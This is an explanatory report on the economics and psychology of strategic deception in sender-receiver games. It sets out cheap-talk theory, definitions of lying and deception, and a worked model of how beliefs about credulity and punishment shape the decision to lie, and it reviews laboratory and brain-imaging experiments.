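# Strategic deception: how beliefs about a partner's credulity and the risk of punishment shape the decision to lie

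## The game in which one player sends a message and another decides whether to believe it

Strategic deception is the deliberate use of messages, false or true, to lead another party into a mistaken belief or action for one's own gain. Economists, psychologists and computer scientists study it with models in which the would-be liar has to estimate whether the other party will believe the lie and whether anyone will punish it. Most of these models are based on the two-player sender-receiver game. The sender knows a fact and sends a message about it. The receiver sees only the message, then chooses an action that determines what both players get.

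The economist Uri Gneezy's *Deception* (2005) describes a car sale that roughly fits this game. Mr. Johnson is about to sell his car for $1,200 and knows that the engine's oil pump does not work well. Suppose the buyer asks about the engine and he says it is fine. She may disbelieve him and walk away, or she may pay a mechanic, who finds the fault. Or she may buy the car, and when it breaks down a month later, work out that he must have known. She then either sues him or decides that the money isn't worth a day in court. Mr. Johnson has to guess at all of this before he answers.

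### Cheap talk and equilibrium

Farrell (1987), in *Cheap Talk, Coordination, and Entry*, used the term cheap talk for communication that is "costless, nonbinding, nonverifiable". Mr. Johnson's assurance is cheap talk only if it costs him nothing to give, commits him to nothing and leaves the buyer no way to check it. A written warranty would not qualify, because it would bind him.

Farrell and Rabin (1996) point out in *Cheap Talk* that such talk has no direct effect on payoffs but a large indirect one, because listeners respond to it. In their example, a firm, Rayco, must give an applicant, Sally, either a demanding or an undemanding job. Only Sally knows whether her ability is high or low, and Rayco wants the job to match it. At first Sally wants that too, since the wrong job would bore her or wear her out, so she can tell the truth and Rayco can believe her. Farrell and Rabin then change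 the payoffs so that a low-ability Sally gets 2 from the demanding job instead of 0, while the undemanding one still gives her 1. Her message still has no direct effect on payoffs, but she now wants Rayco to believe her ability is high even when it is low. She would therefore claim high ability whatever the truth, and Rayco has no reason to listen.

Theorists usually analyse such games by looking for an equilibrium, a set of strategies in which each player does as well as possible given what the others are doing. In equilibrium, the sender is right about how the receiver treats messages, and the receiver is right about how often the sender lies but can't tell which messages are lies. Crawford (2019), in *Deceived while Rational?*, notes that this combines the assumption that each player chooses sensibly given his beliefs with the much stronger assumption that the players' beliefs fit together.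 The second assumption is hard to justify when the players are strangers. Blume, Lai and Lim (2017), in their survey *Strategic Information Transmission*, remark that the concept also doesn't explain how players reach an equilibrium, or whether they reach one at all. A sender who has never met the receiver can only estimate how the receiver will react, and the estimate can be badly wrong. Models in which senders learn start from that estimate.

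### A running game with fixed numbers

The car sale has too many moving parts for arithmetic. Here is a barer game, with numbers invented purely for illustration.

One of two options, A or B, is better for the receiver. Each is equally likely to be the better one, and the sender knows which it is. The sender names one option as the better one for the receiver, who then either follows the message or goes against it. The sender earns 10 if the receiver ends up with the worse option and 0 otherwise. The stake, H, is what the sender gains when the receiver takes the action the sender wants, so here H is 10.

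| What the receiver does | The sender tells the truth | The sender lies |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the message | Better option, sender earns 0 | Worse option, sender earns 10 |
| Goes against the message | Worse option, sender earns 10 | Better option, sender earns 0 |
| Ignores the message and tosses a coin | Sender earns 5 on average | Sender earns 5 on average |

The players' interests conflict more sharply in the running game than Sally's and Rayco's do. In the second version of that example, Sally wants Rayco to think highly of her whether or not she deserves it, so a high-ability Sally is still glad when Rayco believes her. The sender in the running game always wants the receiver to believe the opposite of the truth. Farrell and Rabin mention a case like this only in a footnote, where able workers want to goof off in the easy job and less able ones want the higher salary. Most real sales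 also involve less conflict than the running game. Mr. Johnson, for example, would be delighted to have a buyer believe him if his car were sound. The sharper conflict keeps the calculations simple but makes the receiver's trust look stranger than it usually is.

The sender does not know how the receiver will react to the message. Let q be the receiver's credulity, which is the sender's estimate of the probability that the receiver will act as if the message were true. Two senders can therefore assign different values of q to the same receiver. A receiver who ignores the message and tosses a coin chooses the named option half the time, so q is 0.5. If q is below 0.5, the receiver is more likely than not to do the opposite of what the message says, and when there is no punishment, telling the truth has a higher expected payoff than lying.

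### Lying and deceiving are different acts

That last case is hard to describe in everyday words because the sender says something true but the receiver ends up misled. *Lying and Deception in Games* (Sobel, 2019) offers definitions that can cover it.

In Sobel's definition, whether a message is a lie depends on what the speaker believes and on the meaning both sides accept for the words. A message accepted to mean "the truth is one of these possibilities" is a lie if the speaker knows that the truth is not among them. So "A is better" is a lie when the sender knows that B is better, even if the receiver doesn't believe it and the sender expected that. A vaguer message such as "it's either A or B" would be true, though it would leave out some of what the sender knows.

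Many philosophers would add that a liar must intend to deceive. Sobel leaves intention out, and he cites a study by Linda Coleman and Paul Kay in partial support. They wrote eight stories, covering every combination of whether the statement was false, whether the speaker believed it to be false, and whether the speaker meant to deceive, and asked people which speakers had lied. Each feature made some difference, but the four stories that people most often classed as lies were those in which the speaker believed the statement to be false.

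Deception needs a theory of the listener. In Sobel's definition a message is deceptive if the sender could have sent another one that would have left the receiver's beliefs nearer to the truth. To make "nearer" exact, let μ(·|m) be the probabilities that the receiver attaches to the possible states of the world after hearing message m, and let θ be the true state. Then m is deceptive if there is another message n, one that leaves θ at least possible in the receiver's mind, such that

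μ(·|m) = p μ(·|n) + (1 − p) ρ,

where p is at least 0 and less than 1, and ρ is some set of beliefs that gives the truth no chance at all. The beliefs after m are the beliefs after n with some pure error mixed in.

With two options, this reduces to comparing two numbers. If B is in fact better, and a fairly trusting receiver puts probability 0.8 on B after hearing "B" and 0.2 after hearing "A", then saying "A" is deceptive, with p equal to 0.25 (0.2/0.8). If the receiver is instead suspicious, and puts 0.2 on B after hearing "B" and 0.8 after hearing "A", the true message is deceptive and the lie moves him towards the truth. If he stays at 0.5 whatever he hears, nothing the sender says can deceive him. Sobel treats this last result as a requirement for any sensible definition, because a receiver who ignores the sender may be wrong, but the sender didn't cause the error.

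Two war stories told by Crawford show that a player can deceive without lying. Before D-Day, the Allies placed a fake invasion army in the Thames Estuary to signal that they would attack at Calais. The Germans overdefended Calais, and the Allies landed in Normandy, though Crawford concedes that the real history was much more complicated. In the Chinese novel *Three Kingdoms*, the defeated general Cao Cao must flee along either the easy Main Road or the awful Huarong Road. His pursuer Kongming waits in ambush on the Huarong Road and lights campfires there in plain view. Cao Cao takes the fires for a bluff, chooses that road and is caught. Kongming deceived his enemy as thoroughly as the Allies did, but with a true signal, because he had worked out what Cao Cao would think Kongming was thinking. The number of such layers that a player computes is the depth of mentalising.

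Lies can also fail to deceive when readers expect them. Sobel gives the example of letters of recommendation. If every referee exaggerates and every reader discounts the praise by the right amount, the letters contain lies but nobody forms a false belief.

Neither definition includes harm. Sobel uses a separate term, damage, for a message that leaves the receiver worse off than another available message would have. A doctor who withholds the details of a terminal diagnosis may deceive the patient but still help them. The US Federal Trade Commission's guidelines count a practice as deceptive only if it has a material effect on the consumer, which is closer to Sobel's damage. In the running example, a receiver with the wrong belief picks the wrong option, so the distinction hardly matters. Deception there can mean sending any message, true or false, to induce a false belief or a mistaken action.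 This definition also includes strategic honesty, which is telling the truth now in order to be believed when lying later.

### Disbelief, detection and punishment

"Getting caught" can mean that the receiver didn't believe the lie, that someone established it was false, or that someone punished the liar. A buyer who walks away from Mr. Johnson because all used-car sellers sound the same to her has disbelieved him without detecting a lie, and he may have been honest. A buyer who believes his lie and detects it when the engine fails has already given him her money. A court can punish a witness for perjury even if nobody believed it.

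Punishment can come long after a deceptive message is believed. Crawford describes the case of Henry Blodget, an analyst at Merrill Lynch during the technology-stock bubble, drawing on a paper by Wang, Spezio and Camerer and the regulator's court filings behind it. Merrill rated stocks from 1 (buy) to 5 (sell), and Blodget gave no internet stock a 4 or a 5 between 1999 and 2001. He rated one firm, LifeMinders, a 2 for the short run and a 1 for the long run while Merrill was seeking its investment banking business. The share price fell from $22.69 to between $3 and $5, but the public rating did not change, even though he was calling the stock worthless, in cruder words, in private emails to colleagues. He was later fined millions of dollars and banned from the industry for life. Investors who relied on the rating had bought the stock well before then, so for some years people believed the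 ratings and Blodget went unpunished.

A sender therefore needs a second estimate besides q, the punishment risk r, which is the probability the sender assigns to a lie being followed by a sanction. The sanction, F, is whatever the sender then loses, which may be a fine, retaliation or the end of a valuable relationship. A lie is detected when the receiver or a third party establishes that the message was false. Detection usually comes before a sanction but doesn't guarantee one. If half of all lies are detected and victims punish one in five of those, r is 0.1, and a sender who uses the detection rate as r will be far too reluctant to lie.

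Published models differ in which of these links they leave open. In one game that Sobel describes, from work by Kristóf Madarász, a sender learns whether the state is low or high and reports one or the other. Reporting "high" earns the sender an amount B, whether or not the receiver believes it. The receiver can pay for an audit that reveals the true state, and a sender caught in a false report of "high" loses a larger amount P. Vigilance is the receiver's readiness to pay for such audits. Punishment is automatic once an audit exposes the lie, so detection and sanction are a single event. Because B does not depend on belief, the receiver's credulity does not enter the sender's calculation, and lying has a positive expected gain whenever the chance of an audit is below B/P. In the bare form of the running game, by contrast, belief matters and there is no punishment.

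*Truth or Consequences*, an early laboratory experiment by Brandts and Charness, has one player announce an intended move. Both players then move, and the receiver can pay to punish the sender. The moves reveal whether the announcement was honest, so the receiver can detect a lie without an audit but must decide whether to punish it. The same outcome can follow a true or a false announcement, so the experimenters can distinguish anger at a lie from anger at a bad result.

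Lying would burden some senders even if nobody ever found out. This lying cost, c, includes guilt and the effort of keeping a story straight. Gneezy describes two extreme views of it. For Augustine and Kant, no gain could justify a lie, so c is in effect unlimited, while the selfish agent of textbook economics has a c of zero. *Deception and price in a market with asymmetric information*, a study of markets like Mr. Johnson's, treats reluctance to deceive as a moral cost of ordinary size, and cites the suggestion that buyers trust private sellers without a warranty because many such sellers prefer to be honest.

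The basic version of the running game sets F and c to zero. When either is nonzero, lying can itself lower the sender's payoff, so the game is no longer strictly cheap talk.

### Where the models come from

The philosopher David Lewis introduced sender-receiver games in his work on how language can rest on convention. His example, as Blume and colleagues tell it, was the sexton of Old North Church in Boston, who hung lanterns in the belfry to tell Paul Revere whether the British troops were staying put, coming by land or coming by sea. The sexton and Revere wanted the same thing, so they only had to agree on a code.

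Sobel and Crawford (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, put a conflict of interest into the game. In the standard version, the state is a number, the receiver wants to choose an action equal to it, and the sender wants a somewhat higher action, so the sender is always tempted to exaggerate. Around the same time, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom developed a rival approach in which the sender can withhold information but cannot state a falsehood. Navin Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* sorts most of the later theory into these two families. Models of lying descend from the first, known as cheap talk, because only there can the sender lie.

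Laboratory work specifically on lying came later, and Blume and colleagues credit Gneezy with starting it. His game has nearly the same structure as the running game. Only the sender knows what each of two options pays, and the sender tells the receiver that one of them will earn the receiver more money. By 2017, Blume and colleagues described this literature as growing rapidly, but their survey leaves it out. They covered only games in which money controls the payoffs, and excluded attempts to infer from people's choices how they feel about lying.

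Theory and laboratory experiments still described the sender's beliefs in little detail. Behavioural economists such as Crawford dropped the assumption of equilibrium and modelled players who start from the literal meaning of a message and reason only a step or two ahead. Researchers in multi-agent computing and computational psychology go further and model the sender as an algorithm, with a starting estimate of the partner, a rule for revising it after each round, and a rule for choosing between the truth and a lie. Psychologists can fit such an algorithm to people's choices, and computer scientists can run it against other programs to see which messages it learns to send.

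## How the two beliefs enter the decision to lie

In the running game a lie earns the sender H if the receiver acts on it, which the sender thinks will happen with probability q. The lie also brings a sanction F with probability r, and it costs c in any case. Its expected payoff is therefore qH − rF − c. The truth earns H only if the receiver goes against it, so its expected payoff is (1 − q)H. The lie is worth more when

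q > 1/2 + (rF + c)/(2H).

With H still at 10, a sender who expects a fine of 8 after one lie in four and feels no guilt (F = 8, r = 0.25, c = 0) has a threshold of 0.60. If the sender puts q at 0.7, the expected payoff is 5 from lying and 3 from telling the truth, so the sender lies. At 0.55, lying yields 3.5 and the truth 4.5, so the sender tells the truth despite thinking the receiver would probably believe a lie. A lying cost of 1 (c = 1) raises the threshold to 0.65.

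The perceived probability of punishment, r, and the fine, F, matter here only through their product. A sender who thinks punishment is half as likely behaves like one who faces half the fine, which makes the two hard to separate in data. Being exposed without being punished does not increase rF. This may explain why senders in *Dishonesty under scrutiny* (van de Ven and Villeval, 2015) lied no less when an observer could reveal their lies to the receiver.

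A larger stake lowers the threshold towards 1/2 but never below it. With no fine and no lying cost, the threshold is 1/2 whatever the stake, so a sender with q at 0.51 should lie as readily for a cent as for a million. If rF + c is more than H, the threshold is above 1, and the sender should not lie however credulous the receiver is.

The 1/2 comes from the unusually sharp conflict in the running game. If Mr. Johnson admits that his oil pump is failing, he loses the price he hoped for whether or not the buyer believes him. Lying is therefore better for him whenever its expected payoff is above zero, which is the case when q exceeds (rF + c)/H. With a fine of 8, a risk of 0.25 and no guilt, that threshold is 0.20, so he can gain on average by lying even if the buyer will probably not believe him.

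### When punishment depends on belief

So far we have treated q and r as independent, but whether the receiver believes a lie often affects whether anyone punishes it. Suppose a third party proves and fines half of the lies the receiver disbelieves, and no others. Then r is 0.5(1 − q), and with the fine still at 8 and no guilt, the threshold is 0.583. Suppose instead that half of the lies the receiver believes later come to light and bring a fine, and no others do. Then r is 0.5q and the threshold is 0.625.

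Those thresholds are close together, but the payoffs differ more as the receiver becomes more credulous. The table shows the sender's expected gain from lying rather than telling the truth.

| Credulity (q) | Risk fixed at 0.25 | Fines on half of disbelieved lies | Fines on half of believed lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0 | 0.4 | −0.4 |
| 0.8 | 4 | 5.2 | 2.8 |
| 1.0 | 8 | 10 | 6 |

A credulous receiver is attractive to a liar for two reasons when disbelief triggers an investigation, since she hands over the stake and doesn't complain. But when lies are discovered through their consequences, she ends up holding the evidence, like the buyer whose engine fails.

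Raising the fine from 8 to 20 widens the difference. The expected fine on a lie that the receiver is certain to believe is then 10, which equals the whole stake, so lying is never profitable, however credulous the receiver. If the same fine falls only on disbelieved lies, the threshold is 0.667, and a sender can still deceive a fully credulous receiver without risking the fine. A sender who discovers that a partner is more trusting than expected should therefore revise r as well as q, but whether to raise or lower r depends on how lies are usually discovered.

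### Deceiving with the truth

A sender who believes q is below 1/2 does better with a deceptive truth, like Kongming's campfires, than with a lie. At q = 0.3, the deceptive truth earns the sender 7 on average. Fines and guilt add to this advantage, since a true message incurs neither.

Senders with q between 1/2 and the threshold also tell the truth. They expect the receiver to believe them and would like to lie, but the risk of punishment deters them. Someone who sees only the message can't tell whether the sender was deterred from lying, told the truth in order to deceive, or simply wanted to be honest.

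Gneezy measured deception by counting false messages, and varied the stakes across three treatments. Sutter (2007), in *Deception through telling the truth?!*, repeated these treatments in Germany with 285 pairs of players, paying in euros instead of dollars. After each sender had chosen a message, he asked them which option they expected the receiver to pick. Receivers never learned what the other option would have paid, so they could not detect a lie, and r was zero.

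| | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 | Treatment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sender's gain if the receiver picks the worse option | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| Receiver's loss from picking it | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Senders who lied (Gneezy) | 36% | 17% | 52% |
| Senders who lied (Sutter) | 44% | 35% | 59% |
| Senders who expected the receiver to pick the worse option (Sutter) | 67% | 61% | 89% |

Sutter sorted senders by the message they sent and whether they expected the receiver to follow it. Liars send the false message and benevolent truth-tellers send the true one, both expecting the receiver to follow it. Sophisticated truth-tellers send the true message but expect the receiver to go against it, and they made up 25%, 28% and 32% of senders in the three treatments. Benevolent liars, who send a false message and expect the receiver to go against it, made up only 2% or 3%. Sutter counted everyone who expected the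 receiver to pick the worse option as intending to deceive, which raised the measured rate of deception by 20 to 30 percentage points.

The senders' beliefs fit the rule fairly well. Sophisticated truth-tellers guessed that about a third of receivers follow messages, and benevolent truth-tellers guessed about two thirds. Receivers followed 72% of messages, so the sophisticated truth-tellers guessed too low and would have earned more by lying.

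A sender who expects receivers to be suspicious might still tell the truth on principle, rather than to mislead them. To separate the two motives, Sutter ran the game with teams of two or three and videotaped the senders' discussions. Teams lied only about a quarter of the time, which makes them look more honest than individuals. But of the 52 teams that sent the true message, 37 expected the receivers to go against it, and 34 of those had argued on tape that the truth would earn them more because the receivers wouldn't believe it. The other three didn't want to lie. The tapes are good evidence about teams, but individuals leave no such record and may reason less strategically.

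Deceptive truth-telling also depends on the receiver having only two options. In the running game, disbelieving "A" means choosing B. With more options, a receiver who disbelieves the message has to guess among the rest, and Sutter notes that a third option may remove the selfish reason for telling the truth.

### Ninety games in a scanner

In most of these experiments each sender makes a single choice, but Volz, Vogeley and colleagues (2015), in *The neural basis of deception in strategic interactions*, had each sender play 90 games in a brain scanner. They recruited 34 people and had to exclude a few who almost never lied, almost never told a deceptive truth or never told a plain one. In each game the sender saw what a blue and a red option would pay both players, sent a message saying which colour was more profitable for the receiver, and then predicted which colour the receiver would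 choose. The receiver, in a room across campus, saw only the messages. One randomly chosen game determined the payment. Senders learned nothing about the receiver's choices during the games, so they could not revise q as they played.

Senders lied 60.8% of the time in the 45 games where the option that was better for them was worse for the receiver. They lied 25% of the time in the 18 games where one option was better for both, and 24.7% of the time in the remaining 27, where they earned the same either way. Senders also lied more when they could gain €5 or €10 (55.8%) than when they could gain €1 or nothing (34.2%). They lied less when the receiver stood to lose €10 or more (37.4%) than when the loss was €1 or €5 (47.2%).

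Volz and colleagues used Sutter's test to count deceptive truths, which are true messages the sender expects the receiver to disbelieve, separately from plain lies. When interests conflicted, senders expected the receiver to disbelieve 59.3% of their true messages. Over all 90 games, plain lies made up 42.8% of choices, and adding deceptive truths brought the total to 65.9%.

That total is probably too high. When interests are aligned, a sender who tells the truth and is disbelieved loses money along with the receiver, so the sender gains nothing by deceiving. Yet Volz and colleagues classed 31.7% of the true messages in those games as deception. Pessimism or inattention seems a more likely explanation than deception. The 25% lie rate in the same games is also odd, because a believed lie hurts both players. Some senders said afterwards that they had based their choices on how often and in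 what order they had already sent "blue" and "red", which would produce false messages with little regard to the payoffs. The difference between conflict and alignment is therefore more informative than either rate alone.

In the scans, the right temporo-parietal junction was more active during both kinds of deception than during plain truth-telling. Researchers associate this region with working out what other people think. Senders also took longer to deceive, about 2.6 seconds for either kind compared with 2.45 for the plain truth. Volz and colleagues conclude that brain activity can reveal an intention to deceive behind a true message. But they identified that intention from the sender's stated expectation, so the scans can't confirm it independently.

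A later experiment complicates the brain result. Shuster and Levy (2020), in *Contribution of self- and other-regarding motives to (dis)honesty*, added two options that paid nobody anything, so a receiver who ignored the message had a 66% chance of getting nothing. Senders could then be fairly sure that the receiver would follow the message, and had little reason to think about q. In that game the same region was more active when people told the truth. The region may respond to thinking about the other person for any reason, including sympathy.

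### Asking for the intention a second way

Senders who have just deceived someone may not want to admit it to the experimenter. Blazquiz-Pulido, Polonio and Bilancini (2024), in *Who's the deceiver?*, therefore had 593 online senders play two games with Gneezy's payoffs. One was the usual game, followed by Sutter's question. In the other, the receiver had no choice to make and the option named in the message determined the payment, so a sender had to lie to get the selfish outcome. Combining the two messages with the stated belief gives eight types of sender, compared with four under Sutter's method.

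Sutter's method would classify 68 senders as sophisticated truth-tellers, but 27 of them also told the truth in the second game. Blazquiz-Pulido and colleagues reclassified those 27 as honest pessimists. Of the 69 apparent benevolent liars, 51 lied again when lying was certain to pay, which suggests that their claim to have expected disbelief was an excuse. Of the 233 apparent benevolent truth-tellers, 56 lied in the second game. These corrections raised the share of senders with a deceptive intention from 49.1% to 62.5%.

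The last group is the hardest to interpret. Blazquiz-Pulido and colleagues suspect that these senders told a deceptive truth and then hid it by saying that they expected to be believed. Under the threshold rule, however, they may have been sincere. In the running game with no fine, a sender with a lying cost of 4 has a threshold of 0.70. If q is 0.6, this sender tells the truth and sincerely expects the receiver to believe it. If the message settled the outcome, q would in effect be 1, and the same sender would lie. Blazquiz-Pulido and colleagues tested a similar explanation, based on uncertainty, by checking whether senders whose estimate of trust was nearer to 50% chose different messages. They found no significant effect. This counts against the sincere explanation, though the test didn't measure c, which also varies between people. Without those 56 senders, the corrected share would be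 53.1%, not far above the old figure.

### What the lying cost can absorb

Many people tell the truth even when they expect a lie to pay. In *Masculinity and Lying*, Vorsatz, Sanchez-Pages and Turiegano (2021) ran a game like the running example with 168 male students in Madrid. Students earned an extra 60 cents for a successful deception and a bonus for accurately guessing how many receivers would follow the message. With no aversion to lying, everyone who guessed above 50% should have lied, but more than half of them told the truth. Beliefs had only a modest effect. When Vorsatz and colleagues pooled this game with a version that allowed punishment, students whose estimate of trust was one standard deviation higher were 6.7 percentage points more likely to lie.

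The second game of Blazquiz-Pulido and colleagues, where beliefs about trust played no role, supports the same point. Lying was certain to work and nobody could punish it, yet 258 of the 593 senders (44%) told the truth. They gave up little money by doing so, since the lie was worth 5 pence in two treatments and 50 pence in the third. The share of truth-tellers fell to 30% in the 50-pence treatment.

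Differences in people's aversion to lying can account for all of this. Each sender lies if the expected gain exceeds c, the gain needed to outweigh that person's aversion, so a larger stake leads more people to lie. This also explains why stakes matter in Gneezy's and Sutter's experiments, when they shouldn't if the decision depends only on q.

A fixed c can't explain why the receiver's loss matters. In Gneezy's first two treatments, the sender gained $1 from a successful lie, but the share of liars fell from 36% to 17% when the receiver's loss rose from $1 to $10. Sutter found a smaller drop, which was not statistically significant. However, Shuster and Levy found that most of their 28 participants responded to both their own gain and the other person's loss. How strongly a participant responded to one did not predict how strongly they responded to the other.

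Some of this is ordinary concern for other people, unrelated to lying. Gneezy had other participants choose between the same pairs of payoffs with no message to send and an 80% chance that their choice would count. They took the selfish option 66%, 42% and 91% of the time, compared with lying rates of 36%, 17% and 52%, so people were evidently less willing to lie for the money than to simply take it.

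Hurkens and Kartik (2008), in *Would I lie to you?*, showed that these figures fit a simple model in which some people never lie and the rest lie whenever they prefer the outcome that the lie brings. In terms of the rule, c is either prohibitive or zero, and the receiver's loss affects only whether the sender wants the selfish outcome. Dividing the lying rates by the rates of selfish choice gives 55%, 40% and 57%, so roughly half of those who wanted the selfish outcome were willing to lie for it. Hurkens and Kartik also ran new experiments and could not reject the model. Shuster and Levy's participants fit it less well, since even the most honest of them lied in 17% of trials.

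Battigalli, Charness and Dufwenberg (2013), in *Deception: The Role of Guilt*, instead attach the cost to disappointing the receiver. They assume that a $10 loss disappoints the receiver more than a $1 loss, but less than ten times as much. Guilt should then deter most lies in the second treatment and fewest in the third, as it did. In a simplified version, let g be the guilt that the sender feels whenever the receiver ends up with the worse option, whatever the message was. The gain from lying over telling the truth becomes

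(2q − 1)(H − g).

This kind of guilt leaves the threshold at 1/2, whereas c raises it. If g is less than H, the sender lies to trusting receivers and tells suspicious ones the truth, as a sender without guilt would. If g is more than H, the sender wants the receiver to do well and would tell a suspicious receiver a benevolent lie. No value of c produces this behaviour, which is rare in the experiments.

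Guilt can also disappear where nobody expects honesty. Battigalli and colleagues give the example of the poker professional Phil Hellmuth, who held a ten and a six but told his opponent after the hand that he had held a ten and a jack. Hellmuth wrote that he never lies outside poker. A fixed c can't explain this difference, because it would need one value at the poker table and another everywhere else. Guilt alone doesn't explain everything either. Battigalli and colleagues accept that a separate dislike of lying probably helps to explain why people chose the selfish option more often than they lied to get it.

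If c can change with the person, the victim and the setting, some value of c can fit any honest choice after the fact. c is useful only if a value measured in one game predicts behaviour in another. The two games of Blazquiz-Pulido and colleagues allow a rough check of this. Of the 258 senders who told the truth when a lie was certain to work, 79% also told it when the receiver had to be convinced. Of the 335 who lied when a lie was certain to work, 71% also lied in the other game. Of the 97 who did not lie again, 41 said they expected the receiver to disbelieve them.

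## Why receivers believe lies at all

In the game this report uses as its running example, the sender gains from lying, on average, only if the receiver is more likely than not to believe the lie. But a receiver who knows that the sender profits from her mistakes should ignore the message.

Without punishment or guilt, if both players understand the game, in equilibrium the sender lies exactly half the time and the receiver follows exactly half the time. If the sender lied more often, the receiver would do best to go against every message, and the sender would then earn more by telling the truth. If the sender lied less often, the receiver would do best to follow every message, and lying would earn more. With q at 1/2, a lie and the truth both earn the sender 5 on average, and the receiver can do no better than toss a coin. Crawford gives the general argument that when interests are opposed,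 any information the receiver could use would raise her payoff and lower the sender's, so the sender would do better to send none.

People are more trusting than this. Most of Sutter's receivers followed the message, but they didn't know the payoffs, so they couldn't tell that their interests conflicted with the sender's.

Wang, Spezio and Camerer ran a better test, an experiment modelled on the Blodget case. The sender sees a number from 1 to 5 and reports a number in that range, and the receiver then picks one. The receiver does best by matching the true number, but the sender wants her to pick a number that is higher by b. Both players know b, which is 0, 1 or 2 depending on the treatment. When b is 2, the receiver should ignore the report and always pick 3. Crawford reports that senders exaggerated, but that their reports still rose with the true number. He also reports that receivers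 picked numbers that were too high, even given how honest the senders were.

### Literal receivers and the people who protect them

The simplest explanation is that some receivers take messages literally. Let n be the share of receivers who always follow the message, and suppose the sender can't tell them from the others, who reason as before.

| Share of literal receivers (n) | What the others do | Average credulity (q) | How often the sender lies | Literal receivers get the better option | The others get the better option |
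|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Follow half the time | 0.5 | Half the time | 50% | 50% |
| 0.3 | Follow 28.6% of the time | 0.5 | Half the time | 50% | 50% |
| 0.6 | Go against every message | 0.6 | Always | Never | Always |

At n = 0.3, the literal receivers don't change the average, because the sophisticated receivers follow messages just rarely enough to offset them (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.286 = 0.5). The sender again gains nothing by lying. If the sender began to lie more often, the sophisticated receivers would go against every message, q would fall to 0.3, and the sender would do better by telling the truth. The sophisticated receivers therefore protect the literal ones by acting in their own interest. A literal receiver in this population does no worse than anyone else, so her results give her no reason to change.

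Once n passes 1/2, the protection fails completely. Even if every sophisticated receiver goes against the message, q is still at least n, so the sender always gains by lying. The sophisticated receivers now do very well, because a sender who always lies is as informative as one who never lies, so they have no selfish reason to warn the others.

The break is so abrupt because the running game has one type of sender and two options, and the number of options matters a good deal. *The evolution of lying in well-mixed populations* (Capraro, Perc and Vilone, 2019) uses a game in which the sender reports the roll of a die and gains if the receiver guesses it wrongly. A receiver who disbelieves a lie has five other numbers to choose from, so she guesses correctly only one time in five. With those payoffs, lying is always the sender's better choice once more than one receiver in six is literal. Sophisticated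 receivers can therefore protect a literal minority of almost half when there are two options, but only a small minority when there are six.

Suspicious receivers also don't protect a literal receiver whom the sender can identify, because the sender can set q to 1 for her and lie every time, however suspicious the others are.

### A few steps of reasoning

Most people presumably fall between the literal receiver and the perfectly rational one, in that they think a little about the sender's motives and then stop. *Lying for Strategic Advantage* (Crawford, 2003) presents a level-k model of such people, in which each player starts from a naive picture of the other side and takes k steps of reasoning from there. The naive picture here is a sender who tells the truth or a receiver who believes what she hears.

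In the running game, a level-1 sender lies because he expects the receiver to be credulous. A level-1 receiver expects the lie and goes against the message. A level-2 sender expects that and tells the truth, so a level-2 receiver follows the message. A level-2 receiver therefore acts like a literal one, who hasn't considered the sender's motives at all, and the sender gains equally from lying to either. If 20% of receivers are literal, 45% are at level 1 and 35% are at level 2, then 55% follow the message. So q is 0.55 and the sender does better by lying, even though 80% of receivers have considered his motives.

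The model also accounts for Wang, Spezio and Camerer's results. A level-1 sender adds b to the true number, and a level-1 receiver subtracts b from the report. At level 2 they add and subtract 2b, and so on up to the end of the scale. Senders at every level start from the true number, so their reports are more informative than they would be in equilibrium. A receiver who subtracts less than the sender added guesses too high.

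In Crawford's 2003 game, messages are about plans instead of facts. The sender announces where he will attack, and then both sides choose a place, as in Crawford's D-Day example. Some players are low-level, while sophisticated players know how common each type is and choose the best response to the whole mixture. If sophisticated players are common, the outcome is the same as if nobody could send messages, so lies gain nothing, much as with n at 0.3 above. If they are rare, sophisticated senders choose whichever message fools the most common type of low-level receiver.

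Even sophisticated receivers may lose to sophisticated senders. They can't tell a sophisticated sender from a simpler one who has sent the same message, so they have to act on how likely each type is. Crawford uses this to explain why a clever enemy might let himself be "deceived": he can be right about the odds and still lose to a particular sender. The model also fits the Allies' decision on D-Day to trick the Germans into losing Normandy, even though an undefended Calais would have been worth more. Sophisticated senders don't try for the more valuable victory in any sensible equilibrium of the game.

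The model's weak point is its assumption about how players first picture each other. Crawford assumes credulity, and in his later lecture he says that intuition and limited evidence support this. The evidence is better for games without messages, but there it suggests that players start by picturing an opponent who chooses at random. The result also depends heavily on how many players there are at each level, which a modeller can adjust to fit the case. Level-k models also describe how people play a game that is new to them, and Crawford remarks that with enough repetition even very simple players can learn to play an equilibrium.

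### Inflated language

When there are many possible messages, the sender has to decide how large a lie to tell. Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani (2007), in *Credulity, lies, and costly talk*, study a sender such as a stock analyst who addresses a whole market. The true value is x, receivers want to act on x, and the sender wants their average response to be x + b. A share n of receivers takes the message m literally, and the rest work out the truth from how senders usually exaggerate. The average response is then nm + (1 − n)x, and the sender gets exactly the desired response by reporting

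m = x + b/n.

Suppose a share is worth $10 and the analyst wants the market to value it at $12. If a quarter of investors are literal, the analyst reports $18. The literal investors believe it, the others subtract $8, and the average valuation is $12. If only a tenth are literal, the analyst reports $30, and the average is still $12.

Sophisticated receivers therefore have the opposite effect from the one they had in the running game. As they become more common, the sender has to deceive each remaining literal receiver more badly to get the same average response. If harm grows with the square of the error, as Kartik and colleagues assume, even the total harm rises as literal receivers become rarer. The results differ because a lie in the running game has a fixed size, whereas a sender who wants a given average response can tell a bigger lie when fewer receivers are literal.

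Kartik and colleagues also consider a single receiver who may or may not be literal. A larger claim would persuade a sophisticated receiver to choose a slightly higher action, which the sender wants, but a literal receiver is already choosing a higher action than the sender would like. The sender exaggerates up to the point where these two effects balance. They note that the receiver doesn't have to be literal for this to happen. The sender only has to believe, "perhaps wrongly", that the receiver could be. A mistaken q can therefore lead to exaggeration throughout a market even when everyone in it recognizes the exaggeration.

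These results bear on whether regulators should force banks to separate research from investment banking. If every investor is rational, a bank's bias only makes its advice less informative, so the bank itself would want to remove the bias. But if some investors take its advice literally, the bank gains by deceiving them and may prefer to stay biased. Kartik and colleagues argue that forced separation would protect the literal investors without harming the others.

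These results depend on there always being a higher number to report, as Kartik and colleagues acknowledge. When the scale has a maximum, senders run out of room to exaggerate, and messages reveal the truth only up to some point below that maximum. Blodget's ratings stopped at "buy", so a sophisticated investor who saw that rating could tell that it was inflated but not by how much. The model also leaves out learning, so its literal investors make the same error every time and never notice.

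### Senders who dislike lying

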